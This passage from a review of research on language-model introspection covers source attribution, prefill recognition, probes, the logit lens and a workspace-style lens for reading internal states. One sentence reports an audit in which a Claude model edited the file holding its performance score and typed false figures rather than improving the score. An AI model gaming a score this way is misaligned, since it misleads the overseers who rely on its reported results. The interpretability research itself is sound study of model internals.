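In the second form of source attribution, researchers ask a model where an earlier word or answer in the conversation came from. If its last reply was "bread", they might ask whether the model chose that word or someone else wrote it into the reply. If it answered "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, they might ask whether it took the answer from a document in the prompt or from knowledge it stored during training. A model can answer these questions correctly in three ways.

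A model can try to tell where its earlier answer came from in three ways. It can re-read the text. If the prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", that text is a reasonable guess for the source of the answer "Paris". It can judge how plausible the earlier answer is by comparing it with what it would say now. Or it can use a trace that the earlier computation left in the key-value cache. Only this last method depends on the earlier computation. Anyone with the transcript could re-read it, and a second copy of the model could make the same plausibility judgement. The three methods are hard to tell apart from outside because they all use the cache.

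Models do seem to rely on fresh judgements to some extent. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models recognise part of the text that others wrote and presented as theirs, largely from mismatched style and stray formatting.

### Words placed in the model's mouth

Users can write the start of a Claude model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey asked models for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, such as the one about the crooked painting, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as the reply. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident, which was correct. They could have answered correctly just by judging afresh whether the word fit the sentence, because few readers of that sentence would think of bread.

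Lindsey then injected the vector for the supplied word over the tokens of the sentence, before the word appeared. He used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and varied the layer and strength of the injection. With the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often. It also invented reasons for having said it. In the bread example, it claimed to have meant the word and then backed away from its far-fetched explanation. Lindsey counted this as acceptance, because his measure, the apology rate, includes only replies that call the word an accident.

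Lindsey ran two controls to narrow down the cause. In the first, he injected the vector for a different random word. The matching vector reduced apologies more, so disturbance alone does not explain why the model became more willing to accept the word as its own. In the second, he injected the matching vector only over the later question, after the supplied word. This had no similar effect, so the vector does not work simply by making "I meant to say bread" a more likely answer to the question. He also checked, as before, whether the model could still copy the sentence.

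These results show that the model's answer depends on its state before the word appeared, and on whether the content of that state matches the word. They do not show that the state was a record of an intention. With bread active over the painting sentence, the model may represent that sentence as one related to bread, and a fresh judgement based on that altered state would also favour "bread". Lindsey acknowledges that the answer could draw on anything from the model's representation of the raw words to its late-layer prediction of what it was about to say.

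The model also may not be wrong when it accepts the word. Someone else wrote "bread", but with the vector active the model might have said it unprompted, as it could in Lindsey's experiment on thoughts and text. "Did you mean to say that?" does not distinguish who produced the word from whether the model was inclined to produce it.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops in apologies. Many other Claude models showed smaller drops, but Lindsey compared each model's largest drop across all layers and injection strengths, so some of these could be due to chance. He suggests that attention heads check for consistency. A head's query would represent the word in the reply, its key would represent what the model had been about to output, and a poor match would lead the model to apologize for the word. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, at an earlier layer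 than in his other experiments.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such recognition in open models without injecting anything. They measured entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probabilities spread out. Each of five models had lower entropy while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's answers to the same prompts. Among models with about 70 billion parameters, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (for comparison, a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats), while models with about 2 billion showed essentially none. Trained assistants also largely settled on a topic before writing the first word of a reply, and a supplied opening on a different topic raised their entropy. So an earlier plan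 does leave something behind that affects later processing.

However, when G. and Lindsey asked models directly whether someone had supplied part of a reply, the models used a different mechanism, which acted only just before the judgement. The models do not seem to label each passage as their own or foreign while reading it and then look up the label. The late mechanism could still use cached states, as Lindsey's proposed consistency check would.

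### Did the answer come from the document?

In the main experiment of *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) moved states that the model itself had produced while answering an ordinary question, which avoided the artificial states that injection can create. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a factual question. The document stated the true fact, stated a false one ("The capital of France is Tokyo"), or was irrelevant to the question. The researchers told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the models knew. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer came from "context", meaning the document, or from its own "knowledge".

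The experiment included only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. These made up at least 92% of runs in nearly every condition. The experiment therefore investigates how models produce such reports, not how reliable the reports are in general.

Afendulev and colleagues tested the three routes above as hypotheses: the model re-reads the document, judges the answer against its stored knowledge, or reads a cached trace of how it answered. To test the first, they let the model answer "Tokyo" from the false document, then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one before asking where the answer came from. No report changed in any of the four models, although the model could quote the new document in every run with a replacement. They also let the model answer "Paris" from memory and then inserted a document that said "Paris",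 which had no effect either.

To test the other two hypotheses, they took pairs of runs in which the model gave the same answer after different documents. In one, it read that the capital of France is Paris, answered "Paris" and reported "context". In the other, it read about snow on the hills, answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge". The researchers then copied the cached keys and values of the question and answer from one run into the other. This didn't shift any positions, because all documents for a given question had the same number of tokens. After the copying, the report matched the run that the states came from in 100% of cases, in all four models and in both directions. Copying states between runs with the same kind of document did not change the reports. The question and answer were identical in both runs and each run kept its own document, so neither re-reading the document nor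 judging how well "Paris" fits the model's knowledge can fully explain the reports.

The researchers also looked for the part of these states that affects the reports. In the two smaller models, they computed a direction d, much like a concept vector, as the average difference in cached values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. They then added multiples of d to the cached values or subtracted them. They computed d from some kinds of fact, such as capitals and authors, and tested it on others. At a strength of 3, d reversed 98.9% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model and the document, while random directions of the same length reversed at most 1.1%. Subtracting d could make both models attribute "Tokyo" to their own knowledge every time, even though they could still quote the false document. At a strength of 1, the natural size of the difference,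 d reversed at most 43% of reports.

A further test used no exaggerated strengths. For each value vector, let u be the source direction d scaled to length 1, v_D the vector from the run that supplies the states, and v_R the vector from the run that receives them. The researchers copied the states across but restored the component along u to what it had been:

v' = v_D − (v_D · u)u + (v_R · u)u

If u = (1, 0), v_D = (5, 2) and v_R = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2), which matches the supplying run except in the source direction. The reverse exchange gives (5, 3), which takes only the source direction from the supplying run. The researchers changed the keys similarly, using a rotation that preserves their length. The table shows how often each change reversed the report in the two smaller models.

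| Change made after the answer | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the false document with an irrelevant one | 0% | 0% |
| Copy the question and answer states from the other run | 100% | 100% |
| Copy them, but restore the source direction | 1.1% | 0% |
| Copy them, but restore other directions that differ about as much | 100% | 94.7% |
| Copy only the source direction | 97.9% | 100% |

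Nearly everything that transfers the report therefore lies along these directions. The value directions also affect which answer the model chooses. When the researchers added or subtracted them while the model was answering a question accompanied by a false document, OLMo switched from the document's answer to its own in 71% of cases and Qwen in 51%, even though the instructions told the models to use the document. With opposite instructions, the reverse change made OLMo switch to the document's answer in 85% of cases and Qwen in 73%.

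This is good evidence that a model can use a trace of its earlier computation to report a source, but what the trace represents is less clear. A model that answers "Tokyo" must have used the document, but one that answers "Paris" after reading a document that says "Paris" may have used either the document or its memory. The main experiment copies the states of the whole answer, which requires the same answer in both runs, so it uses the cases where the true source is unknown. The trace might record only that a relevant document was available when the question came, in which case the report would depend on an earlier state but not on where the answer came from.

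Afendulev and colleagues leave this open. They computed another direction from runs that had the same false document but different instructions, which led the model to answer either "Tokyo" or "Paris". Steering only the answer's values along this direction removed 72% of "context" reports about false documents in OLMo and all of them in Qwen. But the two kinds of run also differ in the answer, so the direction may carry information about the answer as well as the source.

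The results extend beyond one-sentence documents. With paragraphs from Wikipedia, copied states determined 97.2% to 100% of reports, and deleting or replacing a false document left at least 98.4% of reports unchanged. The researchers used only one wording of the question about sources and did not test steering on the longer paragraphs.

### Source memory over a conversation

Afendulev and colleagues ask about a source right after a single short exchange. In longer conversations, a model may have to say where a word came from after many others have followed. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this in six open models with a task from research on human memory. On some trials, the model received two words and had to repeat the second. On others, it received one word and had to supply the second. It then had to say whether the second word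 was external or internal, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the question about the source came immediately, either within the same reply or in a later turn of the same trial. Every model correctly attributed all the words it had produced, but accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, reached 94.4% in one reply and 100% over several turns, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached only 47.9% over several turns. Many errors arose because a model had written a different word instead of repeating the supplied one, so the question about its source no longer had a clear answer. That cannot explain the small Gemma's score, because it was right on only 53.5% of the supplied words it had repeated correctly over several turns.

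In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before it was asked where any of the words came from. Without feedback, it now did better on supplied words (76.3%) than on its own (38.5%). Much of this change is a shift in the model's default answer, although Ranjan and colleagues describe it as a reversal of the earlier advantage. The two figures average about 57%, little more than the 50% a model would get by always answering "external". In 376 of 400 conversations, one version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 attributed all of its own words to the experimenter.

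The researchers use d′ to separate real discrimination from default answers. It is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of word, measured in standard deviations. Without feedback, d′ was near 0 for most models, so they could hardly distinguish the sources. Llama 3.3 was an exception, with a d′ of 1.62 in the longer conversations and 2.01 in the shorter ones, where an unbiased judge would be right about 84% of the time.

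Telling the models after each trial whether they had been right had mixed effects. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.28, but it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong (the AUC for distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones by confidence was 0.34). The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3's d′ fell to −0.95, which means that it had some information about the source but tended to give the opposite answer.

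The word pairs came from an earlier study of people, so the models' results can be roughly compared with human ones. People do this kind of task well above chance but far from perfectly, and they tend to mistake words they imagined for words they perceived. Several models did better than people usually do when asked immediately, but much worse after a delay. Without feedback, the models preferred to answer "external", which resembles the human error, although most of them barely distinguished between the sources. People were as certain when they misattributed imagined words as when they attributed them correctly, and the models' confidence after the delay was similarly almost unrelated to their accuracy. Ranjan and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative because the studies differ in design and number of trials.

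People must rely on memory in this task, whereas a model can re-read the conversation to see whether the experimenter supplied the second word. Success in the first experiment therefore isn't evidence that the model used a cached trace of its own computation. In the second experiment, the models may have failed because they didn't find the right passage. The researchers also left the limit on input length at the software's default, so a model would have lost access to the earliest pairs in any conversation that exceeded it. They measured only the models' answers, so the results don't show which of these explanations is right.

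### Memorised material that the output does not reveal

When a document repeats something from a model's training data, the model can produce the same text by reading it or by remembering it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, use their title phrase for the resulting problem, that nobody can tell from the output alone which of the two happened. Their method never asks the model about its source. It runs the model twice, with and without the document, and compares the internal states. For each selected layer ℓ, it computes

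s_ℓ = (h_ℓ,with − h_ℓ,without) · v_ℓ

where the two states come from the last token and v_ℓ is the direction in which such differences vary most. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the training data.

Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 250 Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, and half from after February 2018. The classifier, which also used some measures of the output, reached an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95. Standard methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text reached at most 0.60. This comparison slightly favours the classifier, because the standard methods do not use the two runs. But measures that compare only the outputs of the two runs also did little better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.58, so the useful information seems to be internal.

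The classifier may partly detect differences between older and newer text, because the two sets of passages differ in age. Yu and colleagues found similar results when they matched passages by topic, but this does not remove the difference in age. On another dataset, MIMIR, the method performed at chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where that dataset's two sets of documents came from, but the result is also consistent with the classifier having partly learned to recognise age.

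Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not identify the source of an answer. A model may read the copy it is given even if it saw the document in training, and it may answer from memory about a document it has never seen. Yu and colleagues' method detects an average difference between conditions in which recall is more or less likely, and they state that it does not certify which source any individual answer used. The method also does not show that the model could report this difference, because the comparison requires a second run that the model cannot access while it answers.

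*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) more directly addresses where individual answers come from. It trains probes on a model's internal representations to distinguish answers drawn from the prompt from those drawn from the model's stored knowledge, using a dataset in which the source of every answer can be verified. Such a probe can assign a source to a single answer, but the model itself may name a different source when asked.

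## What an outside reader can decode from internal states

A probe can identify the source of an answer from a model's internal states without anyone asking the model a question. Whether a property can be decoded this way depends on the probe as well as on the model. Even so, researchers often say, based on such results, that the model "knows" the property, and some speak of introspection.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the property of interest is whether they have the same sign. A linear probe cannot detect this, because no weighted sum with a fixed cut-off separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A decoder that multiplies the two numbers is always right. If a later layer of the model does the multiplication and stores the result as a third number, a linear probe on that layer succeeds too.

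If readers can do unlimited work of their own, almost everything is decodable. When a prompt contains some premises and a conclusion, the first layer already holds the words, and a reader that can do logic could work out from them whether the conclusion follows. Its success would reflect its own skill. Researchers therefore choose a class of readers, usually linear ones, and measure how much the state helps the best reader in that class. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) expresses this as

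I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

where V is the class of readers, Y the property, h the state, and H_V the lowest average surprise, in bits, that a reader in the class can achieve. When half of the conclusions are valid, a reader without the state has a surprise of 1 bit. If the state lets it give the right answer a probability of 90% every time, its surprise falls to −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so the state holds 0.85 bits that this class can use. Another class of readers might get a different figure from the same model.

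In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) say that a model "knows" a property at some layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the state there, and "expresses" it to the degree that an observer can predict it from the answer. The definition is clear, but people who know something can usually act on it or say it, and a probe doesn't show that the model can do either. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use "introspection" similarly broadly, to cover signals that they read from a model's middle layers while the model's answer denies the injection. They argue that the text is the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the readings must come from the hidden states. That is also true of any probe that detects an injection, and in neither case has the model reported the injection.

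### Four claims and the checks between them

When someone says that a model "knows" that a bread concept is active, they could mean any of four things:

| Claim | What it says about bread | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A reader can find bread in the activations | The reader succeeds on new examples and does better than it could from the text alone |
| Used | The bread state affects what the model does | Removing or replacing the state changes the behaviour |
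| Reportable | The model can say that bread is active | The answer changes when the state does |
| Represented as its own state | The model has a further state about the bread state | Disputed, as the earlier discussion of second-order representation explained |

Each claim can be true while the ones below it are false. Checks on the first claim began with the worry that a flexible probe can learn almost any labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, while another scores 95% and 60%. The second is better evidence about the model, although its accuracy on the real labels is lower.

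A control task does not test whether the reader could have found the answer without the model's states. Villuri and colleagues therefore compare probes with sources available from outside, such as the text of the answer, the difficulty of the question, a separate text encoder and the model's own logits. In one test, they asked models to write out conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and format, gave an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, while probes reached only 0.82 to 0.84. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which were visible in the text.

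The second claim requires changing the state. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) did this by removing the information that a probe had found and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. For a single direction u of length 1, removal means

h' = h − (h · u)u.

In the earlier example, the state after injection was (8, 7), and its projection onto the bread direction (0.6, 0.8) was 10.4. Removing the bread component leaves (1.76, −1.32) and lowers the probe's probability of bread from 99% to about 7%. If the model still suggests a sandwich, it did not need that direction. *Amnesic Probing* found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property.

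Removing information can make it look unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, or make it look used, because the removal may damage unrelated processing. Recent experiments therefore often exchange one value for another and compare the effect with that of changing other directions. In 2026, for example, Afendulev and colleagues transferred only the source direction between two runs.

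### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, usually a reversal such as an added "not". The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers generated by fixed rules.

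The model's activations did separate the two kinds of problem. The problems came from 30 logical structures, each written for 20 subject areas. The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The probe's AUC was 0.964, where guessing would give 0.5. In the first few layers a probe reached at most 0.60, so the model had to do some processing before a linear probe could separate the two kinds well.

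Most of this information also reached the output. For each problem, the researchers computed the margin

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO),

which requires no probe and no training. The margin alone ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But the model answers YES whenever m is above zero, and m was above zero on every problem. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above that threshold.

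Six made-up margins show how an offset can hide a good ranking:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with a cut-off of 0 | Answer with a cut-off of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2.2 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the AUC is 0.89. The model is right on three of six conclusions with a cut-off of 0, and on five with a cut-off of 2.7. Moving the cut-off doesn't change the order of the margins, so the AUC stays the same.

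In Qwen3-0.6B, a fitted cut-off of about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on structures that the researchers had not used to fit it. With only two possible answers, a margin of 2.93 corresponds to a 95% probability of YES, so the new rule counts anything below 95% as a NO. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin to nearly zero, kept the problems in largely the same order, and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

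Comparing a probe at 0.964 with a model at 50% therefore greatly exaggerates how much is hidden. The information that only the probe can find accounts for 0.076 of AUC in this model and 0.008 in a version with 8 billion parameters. The offset does not seem to come from training the model to please users, because the base model already had one.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish this miscalibration from two other cases. If a probe succeeds while the margin is at chance, the model has computed something that its output doesn't reflect. If both are near chance, a linear probe can't decode the answer from the internal states. This was roughly the result when they asked the model to check the final position of an ant after four to six moves on a grid, where the probe reached only 0.581 and the margin 0.538. Shifting the cut-off also fails when the ranking is reversed. When the 4-billion-parameter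 model had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

The figure of 0.964 also overstates how much about logic can be decoded from the states. When the researchers left out the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions sound implausible by themselves. The evidence is better where they swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". There the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The researchers did not remove or change the direction the probe found, so they did not show that the model uses it. Validity is also a property of the argument in the prompt, so even a model that answered every question correctly could do so by logic, without examining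 its own states.

### Injection signals that fade before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for hidden information about an internal state, which is closer to introspection. Under the plain prompt, an injection that ended before the question raised the probability that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they tested would answer "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The researchers then used the logit lens, a method from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. It multiplies the state at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. The injection covered layers 21 to 42, but the readings for "yes" with and without an injection only began to differ at about layer 48. They differed most around layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The last two or three of the 64 layers then sharply reduced the signal. Information about which concept had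 been injected followed a similar course, but it varied by concept. Under the prompt that gave the most information, readings at layer 62 identified "programming" on 99.9% of trials and "cats" and "bread" on none.

The fading signal does not show that the model had reached the answer "yes" and something then suppressed it. The last layers are as much a part of the model's computation as the middle ones, and the logit lens assumes that both represent words in the same way. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons why the signal might fade, but did not test them. Training as an assistant may discourage claims to introspect, such claims may be rare in the text the model was first trained on, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no".

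The document arguing that AI introspection is possible evidently made the output much more sensitive to the injection. With the document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%, or about 4.4 on the logit scale, compared with a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, or about 0.4, without it. If the document had only shifted the threshold by a fixed amount on that scale, the injection would have raised the probability to about 1.2%. These calculations are rough because they use rounded averages.

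Other prompts also had large effects. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning an injection, average accuracy ranged from 68% to 84% and was highest with a page of meaningless filler text. A model could answer that question from the active concept alone, without detecting the interference. The model did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights as when they correctly described the injection, so it probably could not identify what they had done.

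The document on introspection had the opposite effect in Llama-3.3-70B, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because false reports of an injection rose to 97% of controls. A prompt that reveals a signal in one model can therefore obscure it in another.

Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They looked only at injection trials on which the model coherently answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in controls, but it fell again in the late layers. Because they selected trials that ended in "no", the ratio had to be low at the end, so the informative part is the earlier rise. Even after a large rise, "yes" may still be less likely than "no". If the ratio is 1 to 10,000 in a control, multiplying it by 1,000 still leaves "no" ten times as likely as "yes".

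Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is more robust than the written answers suggest. Their control with factual questions is evidence against a general bias towards answering "yes", but not against the narrower bias they found with questions about hands and cows. The readings are evidence that the middle layers contain the information, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it to detect injections. No one has yet removed the middle-layer signal and shown that reports of injections disappear with it.

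### Decoders that answer in words

A linear probe measures one property that researchers chose in advance, while some other methods describe an internal state in words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, which needs no additional training. Researchers record a state while a model processes one text. They then give the model a second text, such as a list that repeats each word, and replace the state at one position with the recorded one. The model continues the pattern, and the word it produces serves as a description of the recorded state.

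In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The oracles could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when those facts did not appear in the input text and the oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On four test tasks, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use internal states.

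An oracle is still an outside reader, even if it began as a copy of the model it examines. It is also powerful, which makes its answers harder to interpret. If a state represents only Paris, an oracle asked about the country can still answer "France" by using its own knowledge of geography, so the answer doesn't show that the original model represented France.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models are particularly good at explaining themselves. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe what internal features represent, how changes to activations affect the output, and which input words influence an answer, using existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model could, even when the other model was more capable. They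 attribute this partly to privileged access.

A shared format could also explain the advantage in describing internal features. Suppose one model represents bread along (3, 4) and another along (4, −3). If researchers give the vector (3, 4) to the second model, its projection on that model's bread direction is zero, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The second model may encode just as much information about bread, but the vector is in the wrong coordinates. Rotating (x, y) to (y, −x) would correct this. The first model's advantage would then disappear, even though the second model had gained no access to the first one's current state.

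A copy of the first model, if given the vector, would describe it exactly as well as the original would, even though someone handed the copy that state. The advantage therefore comes from having the same weights and does not require being in the state. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a translation between the models and see how much of the advantage remains. The format of a vector matters less for questions about the influence of input words, because researchers can ask these entirely in text. An advantage on those questions could come from the model working out how it would respond, which is closer to self-prediction.

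### Words a model is poised to say

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a set of internal directions that combine several of these properties. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to the state at layer ℓ and position t affects the final state at that position and all later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

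J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the usual rescaling. The logit lens is the same calculation without J_ℓ. Averaging over many contexts emphasizes what a state generally disposes the model to say over how the model uses it in one particular prompt. The method gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the J-space contains the states that are positively weighted sums of a small number of these directions.

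The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model edited the file containing a system's performance score instead of improving the score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. The researchers read this word from the activations, so the example by itself shows only that the information can be decoded.

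To test whether a model uses such states, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two word directions and left the rest of the state unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" along the way. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered "6". The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

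The exchanges also changed what Claude reported. Claude silently chose a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced this with "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This is less surprising than the result about legs, because the method selects directions that make the model say the word. The report could be a direct translation of a state into language, like the push towards "love" in Lindsey's thought experiment. The answer "6" is better evidence, because a direction for saying "ant" would not obviously favour that number.

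Whether a model uses a representation that an outside reader can decode depends on the task. When Claude was given a Spanish passage, replacing its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" made it identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also hold information about the language elsewhere, in a form that guides its writing but did not determine its report. Removing the strongest J-space contents throughout a text reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero, while Anthropic reports that fluency and performance on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same.

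*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains assessments of the work by several outside researchers. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the evidence for a kind of working memory convincing. He considered whether the exchanges might work only because directions such as those for France and Paris are related. In Claude, exchanging the intermediate concept worked much better than exchanging the final answer at the relevant layers, which counts against that explanation. But in his own tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, exchanging the answer worked better for questions that require two facts. He reproduced some other results, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because his setup had errors or the model was weaker.

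In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness accept that some states are available for both report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these states form a single system. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so the directions may share this influence but otherwise work through separate mechanisms.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the J-space with their theory of the human brain, in which information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many specialised processes can use. They distinguish global availability (C1) from self-monitoring (C2). C1 roughly combines the claim that a model can use a state with the claim that it can report that state. C2 requires the system to gather information about itself, such as whether it has made an error, and is closer to the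 claim that a model represents its own states.

They see strong evidence for C1. In one experiment they suggested, Claude read about croissants and the Louvre and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude had to name a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. The model apparently needed this state to hold back an obvious answer.

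Dehaene and Naccache also list ways the model differs from the brain. A transformer has no recurrent activity within a single pass, although its successive layers may partly make up for this. The brain's workspace takes in information in an all-or-nothing way, and the evidence for something similar in the J-space is still incomplete. Anthropic says the experiments do not show whether Claude has experiences.

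There is less evidence for C2, and Dehaene and Naccache call it preliminary. When Claude fails to follow an instruction not to think about something, words such as "damn" and "failure" often appear in the J-space. These may represent the model's own failure, or they may be words that are common in such situations. Dehaene and Naccache suggest looking for states that track the model's confidence, errors and limits of knowledge, which researchers could check against its performance.

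## Reporting the value of a measured internal state

In a state report, a model gives the value of an internal quantity, such as the bread projection of 10.4, and researchers compare its answer with their own measurement. This doesn't require an injection, because activations already vary between ordinary sentences. The scale is a harder problem, since the model cannot determine which direction the researchers chose or what units they use. Researchers can show the model examples with the right answers, ask for a rating and check whether it rises and falls with the measurement, or train the model to give the value.

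### Learning a label from examples

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity and try to change it. Their reporting task has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a direction in the activations of one layer. It is either the direction of a probe that separates moral from immoral acts, or a principal component. (The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the one with the most remaining variation, and so on.)
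2. They run the model on a sentence such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", average its activations over the tokens and project the average on the direction.
3. They turn the projection into a label, 0 or 1, depending on which side of a cut-off it falls.
4. They put many sentences with their labels into a prompt, add a new sentence and ask the model for its label.

The prompt doesn't explain the labels, so the model has to work out from the examples what separates them. Llama-3.1-8B labeled more accurately as it was given more examples. It learned the probe's labels fastest and did better on the early principal components than on the later ones, but it stayed well below the theoretical upper limit for the task. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than their activations have. They do not claim that the task reveals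 abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

### When the text gives the label away

Someone who has never seen the model's activations could also do well at this task. If sentences about kind acts are labeled 1 and those about cruel acts 0, a reader can learn the pattern and label the next sentence correctly. The labels can't be fully independent of the text, because the text determines the activations, and anyone with a copy of the model could recompute them. A more useful test is whether a reader much simpler than the model can predict the labels from the words alone.

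Singh and colleagues ran one test for each kind of direction. For the morality probe, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training it. This still produces a direction onto which every sentence can be projected, but the direction has nothing to do with morality. The models' accuracy dropped to nearly what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. This happened in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, and similarly in a Qwen model.

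For the principal components, they trained a linear probe on the average of a sentence's embeddings, before any layer had processed them. This average doesn't contain word order. With as many examples as the model had in its prompt, the probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The embedding probe shows that a model could succeed without using its internal states, but not that it does. The drop with shuffled labels is also ambiguous, because an arbitrary direction is hard to learn even with perfect access to the activations. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent dimensions that all vary equally, and a learner sees 256 labelled states. If it estimates the direction by subtracting the average state labelled 0 from the average labelled 1, it will be right on only about 56% of new sentences. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a real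 learner might do better or worse. The relevant comparison is with a classifier trained on the activations themselves, with the same number of examples.

As Singh and colleagues describe the task, the labels come from one run of the model and the question is asked in a new one. A sentence that follows hundreds of labelled examples may not produce quite the same state as it did in the first run, so even a perfect report of the current state could disagree with the label. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original results don't demonstrate privileged access, but they don't claim to have shown that models lack it.

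### Belief dominance

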